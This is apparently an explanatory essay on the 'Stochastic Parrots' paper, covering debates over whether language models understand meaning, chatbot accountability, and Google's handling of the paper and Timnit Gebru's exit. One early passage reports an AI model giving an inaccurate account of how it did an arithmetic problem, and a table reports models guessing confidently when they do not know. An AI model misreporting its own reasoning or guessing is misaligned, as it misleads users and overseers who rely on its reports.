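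*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other replies. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because others in their linguistic community have established what the name refers to. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference in the same way. Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the matter by examining models' internal representations, not by thought experiment alone. In a 2022 survey, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

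A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. Its explanation was closer to what people usually write in answer to that question than to a report of what it had done.

### Who answers for the text?

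A person who takes responsibility for what she says will sometimes admit that she doesn't know. In tests published in October and November 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess instead. The percentages below are shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions:

| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
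| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

Two of the strongest models available therefore still give a confident-looking answer about half the time when they don't have a correct one. The warning about fluency is still worth remembering, but Google's much lower figures suggest that predicting text doesn't inevitably lead to guessing.

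A model that declines to answer is still not accountable for the answers it does give, and Bender and colleagues care about accountability at least as much as accuracy. In a footnote, they propose testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

Because they included the organization, the answer depends on law as well as technology. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline was accountable for the text, though nobody there had written it for the passenger. This suggests that accountability and intent are separate questions, and that accountability is much easier to establish.

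### The authors' position in 2026

Bender returned to the phrase in 2026, in a Medium post in May and an IEEE Spectrum interview in June. In the post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she says the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis. On that view, a new model with better test scores cannot refute it. She also accepts that models trained on images and text together may meet a thin definition of understanding.

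The concession about images is consistent with what Bender wrote in 2020. In another thought experiment, she and Koller imagined a model trained on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two. Such a model could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture were jumping. They accepted that a model might learn some meaning if its training did connect words to pictures.

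Margaret Mitchell titled her March 2026 Medium post *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper used the phrase for language models, not for AI in general. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" is not a coherent set of technologies, since people use the term for everything from chess programs to software that predicts protein shapes. She and Nanna Inie would rather avoid such terms. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do.

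However, the 2021 paper seems to do more than describe. It says that careful changes to test data "can" show the absence of understanding, and it cites Niven and Kao's experiment as proof. Experiments could therefore also count against its claim. The blogger SE Gyges objects more bluntly in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calling the core claim "either irrelevant or completely wrong in every detail."

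Bender and Koller had already run into this difficulty in 2020. They considered translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no examples of translations. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answered that accurate translation might not require understanding. That could be true, but one could say the same about any task that a model learns to do.

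The best defense of the phrase is that it describes how developers train a language model, not how well the model performs. If we accept the paper's definitions of "language model" and "meaning," the training contains no meaning, however impressive the results. This is still worth knowing, because it gives readers a reason not to assume that a well-written paragraph has a speaker behind it.

But the defense does not cover the claim that the system lacks "any model of the world." That claim is about what is inside the system, and the Othello experiments count against it. The defense also fits current models less well than it fitted GPT-3, because developers now train many of them on images as well as text and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass an outside check, such as code that runs correctly. Bender and Koller themselves accepted in 2020 that pairing a program's code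 with examples of its expected output would provide "partial grounding."

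## Why did Google tell the authors to withdraw the paper, and were its reasons sound?

On December 3, 2020, the day after Gebru's exit, Jeff Dean wrote to Google's research staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review too late, that it ignored relevant research, and that they had received feedback explaining the decision. Google's stated reasons did not concern the paper's "stochastic parrots" argument about meaning. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text of his email and of one Gebru had sent to colleagues two days earlier. Google did not publish the review itself, so these emails are the best evidence of what happened.

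### From approval to exit

Google approved the paper in early October. Nobody disputes the approval, but the sources differ slightly on its date. Vice reported that Gebru entered the paper for internal review on October 7 and that Google approved it the next day. According to slides by Bender and colleagues, the approval came before the paper's submission to FAccT on October 7.

Six weeks later, on Thursday, November 19, a meeting appeared on Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it started. Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research, was the boss of Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her "it has been decided" that she must withdraw the paper by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, or take the Google authors' names off it.

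Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she cried at the meeting. She spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page response to the objections, as far as she understood them, and sent it on November 27 with a note saying she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders." On November 30, Kacholia asked her to confirm by email that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

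Gebru answered with a list of conditions for staying at Google. On December 1 she also wrote to an internal mailing list called Brain Women and Allies. Much of the email is about diversity. She complained that only about 14 percent of the organization's hires that year were women, although Bengio had managed to hire 39 percent women, and she told her colleagues to stop writing documents about such problems "because it doesn't make a difference." She suggested they focus on holding leaders accountable and on ways to put pressure on Google from outside. She also described the order to withdraw her paper. Google ended her employment the next day, while she was on vacation.

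Dean was not quite accurate when he told staff that Gebru had asked them to "stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). She was scathing about the company's diversity targets and mentoring schemes, but she wanted her colleagues to try something more effective rather than give up.

### Resigned or fired?

According to Dean, Gebru wrote that she would "leave Google and work on an end date" unless the company met her conditions. One was that Google identify everyone he and Kacholia had consulted about the paper. Google refused and, in his words, accepted "her decision to resign."

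Gebru and Mitchell said that Gebru never offered to resign, VentureBeat (2020) reported. Nobody had published the email with her conditions when Data Center Dynamics covered the story, but the descriptions of it are similar. Alabama Public Radio reported that if Google refused her conditions, Gebru would talk to her manager about "a last date." Vice reported that she had offered to take her name off the paper if Google was open about how it had reviewed the work.

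Gebru said she would leave if Google turned her down, and both sides agree that the date was still open. Google then chose the date without her. In the message that ended her employment, which Rappler quoted from her tweets, the company objected to "aspects of the email you sent last night" to her colleagues. Google reportedly considered that email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager." The company immediately cut off her access to its systems. Bengio knew of no resignation, and Gebru learned from her direct reports that she was out.

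Vice argued that California law settles whether Gebru was fired or resigned, because it counts someone who gives a resignation date and then loses the job immediately as fired. The rule does not fit perfectly, since Gebru had asked to agree on a date and had not named one, but "fired" is still the better description of what happened on December 2. Many companies would discipline a manager who urged colleagues to seek outside pressure, but ending someone's employment for that reason is a dismissal rather than the early acceptance of a resignation.

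### The two-week rule

Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper "with a day's notice before its deadline," when Google requires two weeks. But he also wrote that "instead of awaiting reviewer feedback, it was approved for submission and submitted." This weakens his complaint, because whoever approved the paper could have refused if it was too late for a proper review.

Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff group that organized a mass walkout in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, replied to Dean in an open letter on December 7. It wrote that Bengio and a subject-matter expert had first approved the paper in September, before it entered the formal process. It also published figures from Google's review system. Most reviews took place right before the deadline, according to Vice's summary, and 41 percent after it.

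The group was campaigning for Gebru, but its figures suggest that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule, though the rule may still have existed. William Fitzgerald, a former Google PR manager, also publicly doubted Dean's account.

The paper should not have surprised the company either. Gebru wrote that she had told the PR and policy staff about it before the group started writing, and that in two months they had only asked for updates.

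Even if the review had started too late, Google had plenty of time to finish it. The final version was not due to FAccT until January 22, eight weeks after Google's deadline for withdrawing the paper.

### The missing research

Dean gave two examples of what the paper had ignored. He wrote that it "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies" in energy use and left out recent work on reducing bias.

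MIT Technology Review, which had obtained the draft from Bender, reported that it did mention several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper to run, as well as work on measuring bias, but argued that all these efforts had not been enough. This answers Dean fairly well on energy but less well on bias, because measuring bias is not the same as reducing it.

Dean could have made a stronger argument on energy by pointing out that the paper's main emissions figure was far too high. He also found the draft one-sided, and Lissack made a similar complaint after somebody leaked the approved version to Reddit.

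Missing references are easy to add, though, and the authors had asked for suggestions. Gebru said that they had sought comments from people who build large language models, study bias in them, or use them, and from people who might disagree with the paper. They had collected the replies in a document and planned to revise the draft. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was "very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including." The published version cites more work than the draft but takes the same position. For example, both versions state that "it is past time for researchers to prioritize energy efficiency and cost."

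Google also did not usually judge papers on these grounds. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that the company had always checked his submissions "for disclosure of sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review." Eight current and former employees gave a similar account to Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin, who wrote that the standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

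Dean described a more ambitious process, meant "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigor. But when a journal's reviewers find gaps in an otherwise acceptable survey, the journal normally asks the authors to fill them. FAccT's reviewers were also still reading the paper and could have raised the same points.

### The confidential feedback

Dean's statement that the authors "were given feedback about why" Google had rejected the paper is true only in a narrow sense. Gebru wrote that at first she could not find out what the objections were, who had made them, or what she could change. Later she learned that her manager could read her a "privileged and confidential" document that had gone through human resources, but she was not allowed to know who had contributed to it.

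The Walkout group wrote that Google's leadership gave the authors nothing in writing and no opportunity to discuss the concerns with anyone involved or to revise the paper. Dean's email partly supports this. It lists "the exact feedback" among Gebru's demands, and she is unlikely to have asked for feedback she had already received.

Gebru's demand for the reviewers' names is harder to defend by academic standards, because peer reviewers usually stay anonymous. But they send written comments, and authors know in advance how the process works. Gebru said she had never seen the process Google used to stop her paper.

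### Google's motives

Dean's reasons might have justified asking for a revision. None of them explains why Google would not wait for one.

Google let the authors choose between withdrawing the paper and removing the Google employees' names. The second option would have let Bender and McMillan-Major publish it with every supposed gap still in it, which suggests that Google's managers cared mostly about the company's association with the paper. They may have been worried about Google's scholarly reputation or about its products. But a company concerned only with scholarship would have had little reason to refuse a better version.

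Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year. Three employees said the review began in June. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and PR teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters also listed the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services as sensitive topics.

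In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One case involved a study of content recommendation technology. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges." Google declined to comment on the story.

It is unclear whether the "Stochastic Parrots" draft went through the sensitive topics review, though some evidence fits that explanation. The draft could have qualified because it discussed bias in the kind of model that Google was using in search. Dean wrote that a "cross functional team" had examined the paper, which suggests that people from outside research took part. Gebru said that her team had been made to water down earlier results after talks with PR and policy staff, and that she had expected a similar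 request this time.

Critics saw a commercial motive. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used censorship to retaliate against Gebru. She pointed out how profitable language models were in search, which had brought Google $26.3 billion in the latest quarter. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, noted that Google also gained when other companies used BERT, because it ran best on Google's own chips, which those companies could rent only through Google's cloud service.

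However, Kahn gives a good reason to doubt that money explains everything. OpenAI depended far more on large language models than Google did, because GPT-3 was its only commercial product. Yet OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described some of the same problems with bias and energy, and the paper won a best paper award that December at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kahn suggests that very large companies may simply dislike paying people to criticize their technology in public.

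Other evidence also weighs against a general ban on the subject. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google coauthors. He had also encouraged Gebru to think about the downsides of large language models. He could have done that and still objected to what she then wrote, but it makes a long-standing plan to suppress the research less likely.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not know why this paper had caused so much trouble and did not think it was the only reason for her exit. She described her two years at Google as "constant fighting." People there had raised concerns about making her a manager, and she wrote that the year before, she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue the company. This history might explain why Google ended her employment so abruptly, but it does not explain well why Google ordered the paper withdrawn,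 because that order also affected four of her colleagues.

### Publication and after

FAccT's primary reviewers had finished reviewing the paper before the story broke, so the publicity did not compromise the anonymity of the review. The conference accepted the paper on December 22. When the final version was due in January, Google still did not let its employees put their names on it.

That is why Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson are not listed as authors. Gebru no longer worked for Google, so she could sign the paper, and she gave her affiliation as Black in AI, a nonprofit she had cofounded. Mitchell was still an employee and was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell." Google fired her on February 19, 2021, and the authors presented the paper at the conference in March.

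By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition protesting Gebru's dismissal. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to investigate how she had left. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted the sensitive topics review was confusing. Google's research executives promised a smoother process by the middle of the year, starting with a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. With a questionnaire, researchers could learn earlier which papers were likely to meet objections, but it would not have prevented Dean and Kacholia from overruling an approval Google had already given.

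In April 2022 Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as BERT. The paper cited "Stochastic Parrots," and its authors included Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Jeff Dean. Bloomberg's headline, as listed on Bender's *Stochastic Parrots* page, was "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm."
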